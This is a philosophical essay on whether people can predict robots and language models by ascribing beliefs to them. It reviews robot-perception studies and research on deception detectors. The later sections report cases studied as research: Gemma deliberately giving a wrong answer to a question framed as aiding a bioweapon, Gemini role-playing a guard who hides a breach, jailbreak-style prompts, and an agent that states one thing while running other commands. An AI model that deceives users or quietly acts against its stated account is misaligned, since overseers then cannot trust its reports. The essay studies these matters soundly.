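Most research in this area has asked people to describe robots rather than predict what they will do. The best-known questionnaire is the InStance test, which Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) gave to 106 Italian speakers in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* It has 34 items, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub and two sentences about what it is doing. In one item, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's cards while he is looking away. People move a slider towards "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" or towards "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

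People leaned towards the mechanical sentences but also chose a substantial number of the mental ones. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) later revised the test in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* and reported from two studies that the revised version's structure was statistically reliable.

Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that the questionnaires are reliable but measure something other than what their names suggest. They measure whether people ascribe mental states to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on those states. An observer can't predict anything from mental states without some assumption about how they lead to action. For example, if she knows that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes that its dock is in the kitchen, she still can't predict where it will go unless she assumes that it does what its beliefs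 and desires make reasonable.

Datteri suggests that people may instead connect a robot's beliefs to its behaviour by fixed rules, such as "if it wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room". In ordinary cases, this gives the same prediction as assuming that the robot is rational, but the two can differ when something unusual happens. If there is a bin in front of the dock, an observer who thinks that the robot is rational might expect it to look for a way round, while the rule covers only which way it turns.

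The rules can also be faulty. Suppose a household robot has been told that if it is Friday, it is laundry day, and its owner announces on a Tuesday that today is laundry day. An observer who knows that the robot infers the "if" part of a statement from the "then" part will predict that it now believes it is Friday. The observer can describe this lapse by ascribing beliefs and a faulty rule to the robot, an approach Datteri calls a kind of "mentalistic design stance". This answers Stich's objection that the intentional stance cannot describe such lapses.

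Accident investigators already do something like this. They explained why the San Francisco robotaxi pulled over by citing the car's false finding and a fixed rule, without needing to assume that pulling over was reasonable.

Datteri also doubts that the questionnaire's mental and mechanical sentences differ as much as intended. One pair is "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". The second is meant to be mechanical, but a robot that tracks a hand has an internal state that changes as the hand moves, and so arguably represents where the hand is. Ratings from the test's development support him. Marchesi and colleagues had 14 philosophy graduates rate draft sentences from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 10 (wholly mental). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers then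 rewrote the least clear sentences, but the finished test still included "tracked".

His main criticism seems right about prediction but goes a little too far about explanation. Someone who says that iCub leaned over to cheat is already treating the movement as a sensible way to see its opponent's cards, so she has assumed some rationality. The questionnaire doesn't test whether she expects any further rationality from it. Researchers could test this by asking her which card iCub will play next. If she really thinks that iCub has seen its opponent's hand and wants to win, she should expect it to play a card that takes advantage of what it saw.

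### Predicting without beliefs

People can also do the reverse, and treat a robot as rational without ascribing beliefs to it. Datteri's example is rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John Anderson proposed for explaining human memory and reasoning. The analyst specifies the system's goal, describes the environment it is adapted to, and makes a few assumptions about its limits, such as how much it can store. She then works out what behaviour would be best and predicts that the system will behave that way, whatever goes on inside it. The formal measures of agency applied to game-playing programs are somewhat similar, since using them involves ascribing a goal to the agent and taking its knowledge for granted.

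Rational analysis works well for the vacuum cleaner at the edge of the black rug. Suppose that in the homes it was designed for, one weak infrared reading in twenty comes from a real drop and the rest come from dark rugs. Suppose also that a fall counts as a loss of 100 and an unswept rug as a loss of 1. Driving on whenever the reading is weak would lose 5 on average, and backing away would lose 0.95, so a well-adapted robot backs away. This predicts the robot's retreat without assuming that it takes the rug for anything. If the only reason to say that the robot misrepresents the rug were that saying so helps us predict the retreat, rational analysis would remove that reason.

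However, the method works less well for errors that depend on one robot's recent history. To predict that Pepper will point to the wrong basket, an analyst could say that its goal is to point to the ball and that things in its environment usually stay where people put them. The best policy is to point to wherever it last detected the ball. But she can't apply that policy unless she keeps track of what Pepper detected before someone drew the curtain. This record of the ball's last known position functions much like a belief, and it can be false. She also has to know whether the curtain blocks the camera, because Anderson's description of the environment includes only what the system can access. A wrong guess about the sensors would mislead her, as it misled the viewers.

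Datteri suggests adapting an experiment with one-year-olds, published by Gergely and colleagues in 1995, to study whether people think robots are rational. One group of infants repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach a certain place. Another group watched the ball take the same path when the obstacle was not in its way. Both groups then saw a scene with no obstacle. Infants from the first group were more surprised when the ball took the curved path than when it went straight, even though they had seen the curved path before. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest route.

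Datteri thinks the experiment tests for both mental states and rationality. But the infants needed to consider only a goal and an obstacle and to expect an efficient route, which by his own distinction is closer to rational analysis. To test whether people ascribe beliefs to a robot, an experimenter could let it detect an obstacle, then remove the obstacle while the robot faces away. People who ascribe beliefs to the robot and think it rational should expect it to curve around the empty space, while those who consider only its goal and the room as it now is should expect it to go straight.

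### One robot and three explanations

Engineers can also choose how a robot explains itself, and people already expect robots to use mental language. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) collected the explanations that people would expect. One person wrote of a robot that did not look very human, "Because the robot knows the users temperature preferences". Another wrote that a robot had noticed that a fuel tank was low. Words like "knows" and "noticed" apply only when the robot is right, so these answers are not evidence that people can understand a robot's mistakes.

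*A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing how explanations of a robot's behavior affect the way people interpret it. A small wheeled robot drives around a simulated bookshop or house, and a language model describes its actions in one of three styles. On the way to the shelf of wellness books, the robot may say that it believes it knows where it is going, that the goal of its movement is to reach the shelf, or that it is publishing a certain velocity command. The researchers plan to show people the same video with different explanations, or none, and compare which mental states they ascribe to the robot.

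The paper has no results from participants. It presents sample conversations as its results, and these show that the software can produce the three styles. It therefore provides no evidence yet about whether mental language makes people ascribe more beliefs to a robot or helps them predict what the robot will do.

The conversations also include a false explanation. When the robot sets off for the wellness shelf, its mechanical explanation gives a velocity of −1.56 in one direction and −1.59 in another, but these numbers are the shelf's coordinates. The language model has apparently copied the destination instead of giving the speed. If people predicted the robot badly after reading this, we couldn't tell whether mechanical explanations are unhelpful or whether the error misled them. Researchers using the platform would need to check that all three explanations are true and contain the same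 information.

Pisaneschi and colleagues want to know which styles help people predict a robot and which only make them trust it more. To find out, they would also have to ask people for predictions, because comparing the mental states that people ascribe would not answer that question. Suppose someone moves the wellness shelf without updating the robot's map. All three styles, if accurate, should lead people to expect the robot to drive to the old place, but people's expectations about what happens next might differ. Someone who has read that the robot wants to reach the wellness books may expect it to look around for them, while someone who has read that it is driving to stored coordinates will expect it to stop there, which is probably what it would do.

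### What people ascribe and what they may ascribe

These studies show that people readily ascribe beliefs, goals and perceptions to robots, at least when researchers ask them to explain or predict what a robot does. It is less clear what people mean when they do this. Thellman and Ziemke note that someone may describe a robot's behaviour as if it had a mind and then deny that it has one, and they see no evidence that believing or denying this affects a person's predictions. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that people can ascribe a belief to a robot without taking some view about whether the belief is real. People might think that the belief literally exists, that it is part of a story, or that it is shorthand for something that is not mental.

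People could be wrong whichever of these they think, so a survey cannot settle whether they are entitled to ascribe the belief. This is especially clear in the ball experiments, because the Pepper in the videos could not see anything. In a practice trial without a curtain, 22 viewers made a prediction, and 20 of them correctly expected Pepper to point to the basket with the ball in it. The obvious ascription, that Pepper had seen the ball go in, gave them the right answer but was false, as it would be for Dennett's remote-controlled puppets.

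How much these findings matter for whether we are entitled to ascribe beliefs to robots depends on what we mean by ascribing them. If we mean only that doing so helps us predict what a robot will do, experiments like these are the right evidence. So far they suggest that it helps little when people meet an unfamiliar robot, and more once they have watched it for a while or can see the limits of its view. None of the experiments compared people who ascribed beliefs with people who had an equally accurate description of the robot's design, so they don't show that ascribing beliefs leads to better predictions than knowing the design.

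If an ascription is a claim that there is a real pattern in the robot's behaviour, people's failures to predict the robot count much less against it. The builders who misjudged Pepper's view may have missed a real pattern, as Dennett's Martians do. If a robot reliably reaches for what its camera has covered and searches for everything else, someone who knows the camera's angle can predict it quite well from the intentional stance. If the claim is about a state inside the robot, only the robot's records or inner workings can confirm it, however many people agree.

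The experiments show how to treat a bystander's account of a machine's mistake. Suppose a witness says that a delivery robot saw a child step off the kerb and kept going. She saw the child, and she has probably assumed that anything with a camera pointing roughly that way did too. An investigator should ask where the robot's sensors were pointing before asking what it wanted. The witness may have reasoned well from her assumption, and she may be just as confident if it is false.

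## Language models whose beliefs shift with context

A programmer asks Gemini, Google's language model, for help with a Python project, and the commands it suggests keep failing. She decides that Gemini thinks she manages her software packages with virtualenv, when she uses a different tool, Poetry. She tells Gemini that she uses Poetry and tries again. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give much the same example to show how easily people take the intentional stance towards language models, and how often it helps.

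Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ascribe a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. They think an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but isn't necessary, which puts them close to Dennett. They needed a definition of belief because they were studying deception detectors, methods for recognising when an AI system is trying to mislead people.

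### Lies and mistakes

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it believes this, it has made an honest mistake. If it believes the capital is Canberra, it has knowingly given a false answer, but it may not be deceiving anyone, because it may be writing lines for a character in a story. Strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues define it, also requires trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The model can give the same answer in all three cases, so nobody can test a deception detector without knowing what the model believed and wanted.

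In one of their examples, Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, received a multiple-choice question about viruses. The prompt included a statement that the right answer would help the user make a biological weapon and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have known that the answer was wrong, but someone trying to fool the user would probably not have admitted it. Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to leave out the explanation.

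To produce examples of lying, researchers often find out what a model believes in an ordinary conversation and then put it in a situation that encourages it to say something else. If it does, they label the answer a lie. This assumes that the model still holds its original belief. Smith and colleagues tested the assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message) that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then answered that it was Qwen, which looks like a lie.

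Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, and compared its answers about itself with its replies to scenarios from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty. In one scenario, Gemini plays a guard who has to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about the guard's posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers told Gemini after such scenarios that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always said it was Gemini. When the system prompt had told it that it was Qwen, the same message did not work. Gemini changed its answer only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safeguards. Smith and colleagues concluded that the system prompt had really changed Gemini's belief about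 itself, so its answer was better described as honest.

The researchers considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, and rejected this because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. But a model that was just following instructions could also respond differently to the two prompts. If its developer tells it to pretend, it can stop when a user says the pretence is over, whereas a model told simply that it is Qwen has no pretence to stop. One version of the prompt even told the model what to answer if a user asked about its background.

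A better test would give the model a task, other than answering users, that depends on which model it is. Suppose Gemini has to load a settings file and finds one for Gemini and one for Qwen. If it loads the one for Qwen, a false belief that it is Qwen explains the choice better than an instruction about how to answer questions does.

### How far a single belief predicts

Smith and colleagues report that language models' beliefs are less stable than those of humans or animals and depend far more on context. They base this on case studies like the one with Qwen, mostly of models from 2025, and did not measure the difference.

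If they are right, the usual way of finding out what an animal believes will often fail with a language model. A researcher can move an animal's food and watch where the animal looks for it. If she describes a new situation to a model, she may change its beliefs, start it role-playing or give it a reason to lie, and she may be unable to tell which has happened. She also knows less about the model's goals. A hungry animal wants food, so its movements are evidence of where it thinks the food is, but researchers disagree about what drives a language model has, if any. As with the robotaxi in the flood, she can then explain the same behaviour by revising either the belief or the goal she ascribes.

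Changing a belief can be reasonable, however. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) counts any change in a model's stated answers or choice of actions after it reads more text, whether someone was trying to persuade it or it was only doing research. People are supposed to change their minds when they do research. It may even have been fairly reasonable for Gemini to accept that it was Qwen. Unlike a person called by the wrong name, who has memories and a passport as evidence, Gemini has only what remains from its training and what is in the conversation, and developers usually know which model they are using.

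In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how well a single belief predicts a model's answers. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. They asked about each case in 16 ways, sometimes requesting a probability and sometimes a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

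They then supposed that one number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. In a simplified form of their model, if acting is worthwhile when the probability is above *t*, and *P* is the probability that the model acts, then

*P* / (1 − *P*) = [ (*z* / (1 − *z*)) / (*t* / (1 − *t*)) ]^β

where β measures how closely the model's decisions follow its belief. Suppose a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one if not, so that it is worth taking when the probability is above a third. If β is 3, a model with a belief of 0.6 will take the bet about 96% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.2 about 11% of the time.

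Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models they tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Those models often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet than when it described the same decision in terms of how bad each error would be. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this effect.

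Even so, a model's belief about a case could vary without any new evidence. The researchers had two other models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write out their reasoning about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which reasoning came before them. People also reach different conclusions when they rethink a question, but the experiment did not compare models with people.

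These results don't contradict Smith and colleagues, because Smolin and Wilder asked for single decisions and gave the models no character to play and no reason to lie. Ascribing a belief to a capable model seems to work well when someone wants its judgement, but less well when they suspect the model is hiding that judgement, which is when a deception detector would be most useful.

### Whose belief it is

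In the security scenario, we could say that the guard, a simulated character, knows about the breach and is lying to the president, while Gemini is lying to nobody. Keeling and Street argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) that we can make sense of such characters as having minds, so it may be useful to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires that last through a conversation. They also deny that a character must belong to a single model, since a service such as ChatGPT may use several models to produce one conversation.

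In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible ether. Prompting alone made the model take on the character's identity every time. The researchers then used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones, with scores scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

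Prompting changed the model's statements but had little effect on its internal representation of what was true. Even training the model further on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers presented one of these beliefs as the model's own statement and then objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by it 14% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then stood by the beliefs 62% of the time.

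A Victorian physicist would not have given up the ether as easily as the shallower character did. Someone who ascribes the physicist's beliefs to that character will therefore predict its first answer well and its second badly. It is less clear what the model itself believed, because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, their probes may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

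A second option is to ascribe the belief to the model in one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or a particular computer. He ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to this entity, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it does. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates his view by comparing the entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though computers in different places run it.

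On this view, Gemini can take itself to be Qwen in one conversation and Gemini in another without contradiction. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) also defend this view in *Where is the Mind?*, arguing that the network's processing connects earlier and later parts of a conversation somewhat as memory does. But they think two views that identify the mind with a persona are promising alternatives.

Others would not ascribe beliefs to the model at all. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. They accept that people can still learn from the output. If they are right, a model that outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has neither lied nor made a mistake, because its output has no meaning.

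One might also refuse to ascribe beliefs to language models because they learned to imitate people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes this argument about consciousness. Animals don't learn pain behavior by copying others in pain, whereas a language model learned to describe experiences from text by people who had them. The same argument seems to apply to belief, since a model may sound like a believer only because believers wrote its training data. This won't persuade someone who agrees with Dennett. On his view, a model has a belief if it imitates a believer so well that this single belief predicts its decisions about hundreds of patients, and nothing more is required.

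Goldstein and Levinstein are less sceptical. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation, but they are tentative about whether the models' outputs are stable enough for the models to have beliefs and desires.

If ascribing beliefs is justified by what it predicts, we don't have to ascribe them all to the same thing. The belief that Paris is the capital of France predicts Gemini's answers in almost any conversation, so we can ascribe it to the model. The belief that a programmer uses virtualenv predicts only what happens in her conversation. Smolin and Wilder found evidence for both kinds of belief. They could predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same piece of reasoning, but answers that followed a different piece were usually still informative.

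### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme for working out what a model believes by looking inside it. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and someone can believe it, want it or merely suppose it. Chalmers wants methods that identify both the proposition and the attitude. Finding that a model's concepts of killing and of humans are active doesn't show whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a model that believes banks often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as its goal.

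Chalmers's eventual aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers compares this project with one by the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out his beliefs and desires. For an AI system, the interpreter would start from the network's structure, activity and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Donald Davidson had asked how to work out beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, and Chalmers places Dennett in Davidson's tradition.

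To get from these facts to beliefs, Chalmers draws on information and use, which are also two of Harding's criteria for representation. Researchers look at what causes a state, then change the state and see what else changes. He counts Dennett's kind of interpretation as a theory of use, because Dennett infers beliefs and desires from what a system does. He notes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine the two.

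For the programmer's conversation, the method might go as follows:

1. Researchers find a pattern of activity in Gemini that normally occurs when a user's project relies on virtualenv.
2. They suppress the pattern, and Gemini stops suggesting virtualenv commands.
3. They ask which attitude makes sense of this. If Gemini is trying to help and takes her to be using virtualenv, its commands are reasonable. If it wanted her to switch to virtualenv, it should keep recommending the tool after she mentions Poetry.

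Looking inside the model gives the interpreter more evidence, but it doesn't replace the intentional stance, because the third step still relies on the rationality assumption.

Current methods are far from producing a thought log. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as if it had a new belief. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome with a name, it did not produce "Eiffel Tower". To train probes, researchers must already know which statements are true, and it is unclear how to extend probes to goals. Some models reason in writing, which looks like a thought log, but the written reasoning is often incomplete or gives the wrong reasons for an answer.

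A thought log would also have to show when a belief depends on context. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answer changes with the prompt is making different judgements at different times and has no stable belief on the matter. He compares this to people who only half believe something. He also avoids the dispute about whether models have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat could have.

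### The world or the words

A log can record a model's belief about Poland only if something in the model is about Poland and not just about the word "Poland". In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller questioned whether language models can meet this kind of condition, using a story about an octopus. The octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders. They argued that it cannot know what messages about coconuts mean, because it has never encountered a coconut.

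Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the possible reply that language models represent the world by sharing some of its structure. A map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match those between places in the city. Researchers have found similar matches in language models. For example, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity.

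Williams argues that the model's activity represents colours only if the model uses the match between them. The relations between its internal states must affect what it does, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the colours themselves. A match alone is not enough, because it may be a coincidence, or the activity may match how people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours.

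A 2024 study that Williams discusses provides some evidence of the first. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that models seemed to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular pattern to their activity. Adding the same pattern when a model was about to produce "China" made "Beijing" more likely. For countries and capitals, though, adding the pattern had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second requirement depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to state the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write next, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

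He decides between these tasks by looking at what training rewarded, much as teleosemantic theories look at what natural selection favoured. In the first stage of training, a model adjusts itself to predict the next piece of text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that people complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of *q* and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss, which training tries to reduce, is

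−[0.7 × ln *q* + 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)]

A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.39, so training would push the second model back towards the popular mistake. By this standard, a model misrepresents something only when it predicts the text badly.

Developers usually train chatbots further using people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that if the raters prefer true answers because they are true, the model acquires the task of giving true answers, and "Warsaw" becomes a mistake about Poland. This seems right for questions whose answers the raters know. But if all the raters believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the training would reward "Sydney", and it would be unclear whether the model's task was to be right or to satisfy the raters.

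Next-word training doesn't prevent a model from having states about the world. Othello-GPT is a small example, since it learned only to predict moves but seems to keep a record of the board. Williams points out that a model could predict the words of someone bad at geography by starting from the real capital and then adjusting its answer. If it outputs "Sydney" as that person's answer for the capital of Australia, the prediction may be correct and its internal record of the capital may be true. If the internal record were also "Sydney", the prediction would still be correct but the record would be false. We therefore have to judge the output and the internal state separately.

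Williams suggests an experiment to test whether a model has such a record. Researchers could adjust its internal states to better match either the real capitals or the cities people most often mention with each country. If matching the real capitals improved its performance more, the model would be relying on them. Better performance means better predictions for a model that has had only the first stage of training, and truer answers for one trained on ratings. In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They pushed models' internal states away from the true coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at naming the countries those cities were in. But the researchers judged the answers by truth, although the models had learned only to predict text, and they didn't try adjustments based on word use.

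Even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a belief is defective if it is not true, but that some other representations can be false without being defective. A model could represent Sydney as Australia's capital in order to write a character's lines, and this would not be an error.

### A robot can look again

Stanley, the desert car, was a simpler case. Its map came from lasers, its task was to cross the desert, and a phantom obstacle on the map was false because the road was flat. Nobody could have added an obstacle to the map by telling Stanley there was one. A text-only model learns about Kraków when somebody mentions the change, and has no other way to check whether that person is right.

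Murray Shanahan (2024) makes a similar contrast in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. We can't ask a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water, because it doesn't share our surroundings. Shanahan urges caution about using the word "belief" for such systems, but thinks less caution is needed as developers add cameras and ways of acting. He writes that the word applies most naturally to creatures whose behaviour changes when they find things out by interacting with the world.

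Many models now work as agents that can read files and run commands, which puts them somewhere between a chatbot and a robot. If Gemini wrongly believes that a project uses virtualenv, it can open the project's files, see that the project uses Poetry and change its commands. The files then show that its earlier belief was false, whatever the programmer said. Smith and colleagues also think that agents may provide better evidence of deception, because what they do can contradict what they say. Suppose the system prompt states that the project uses virtualenv, and the agent repeats this to the programmer. The agent is probably mistaken if it also runs virtualenv commands, but if it quietly runs Poetry commands instead, it knows that the statement is false.
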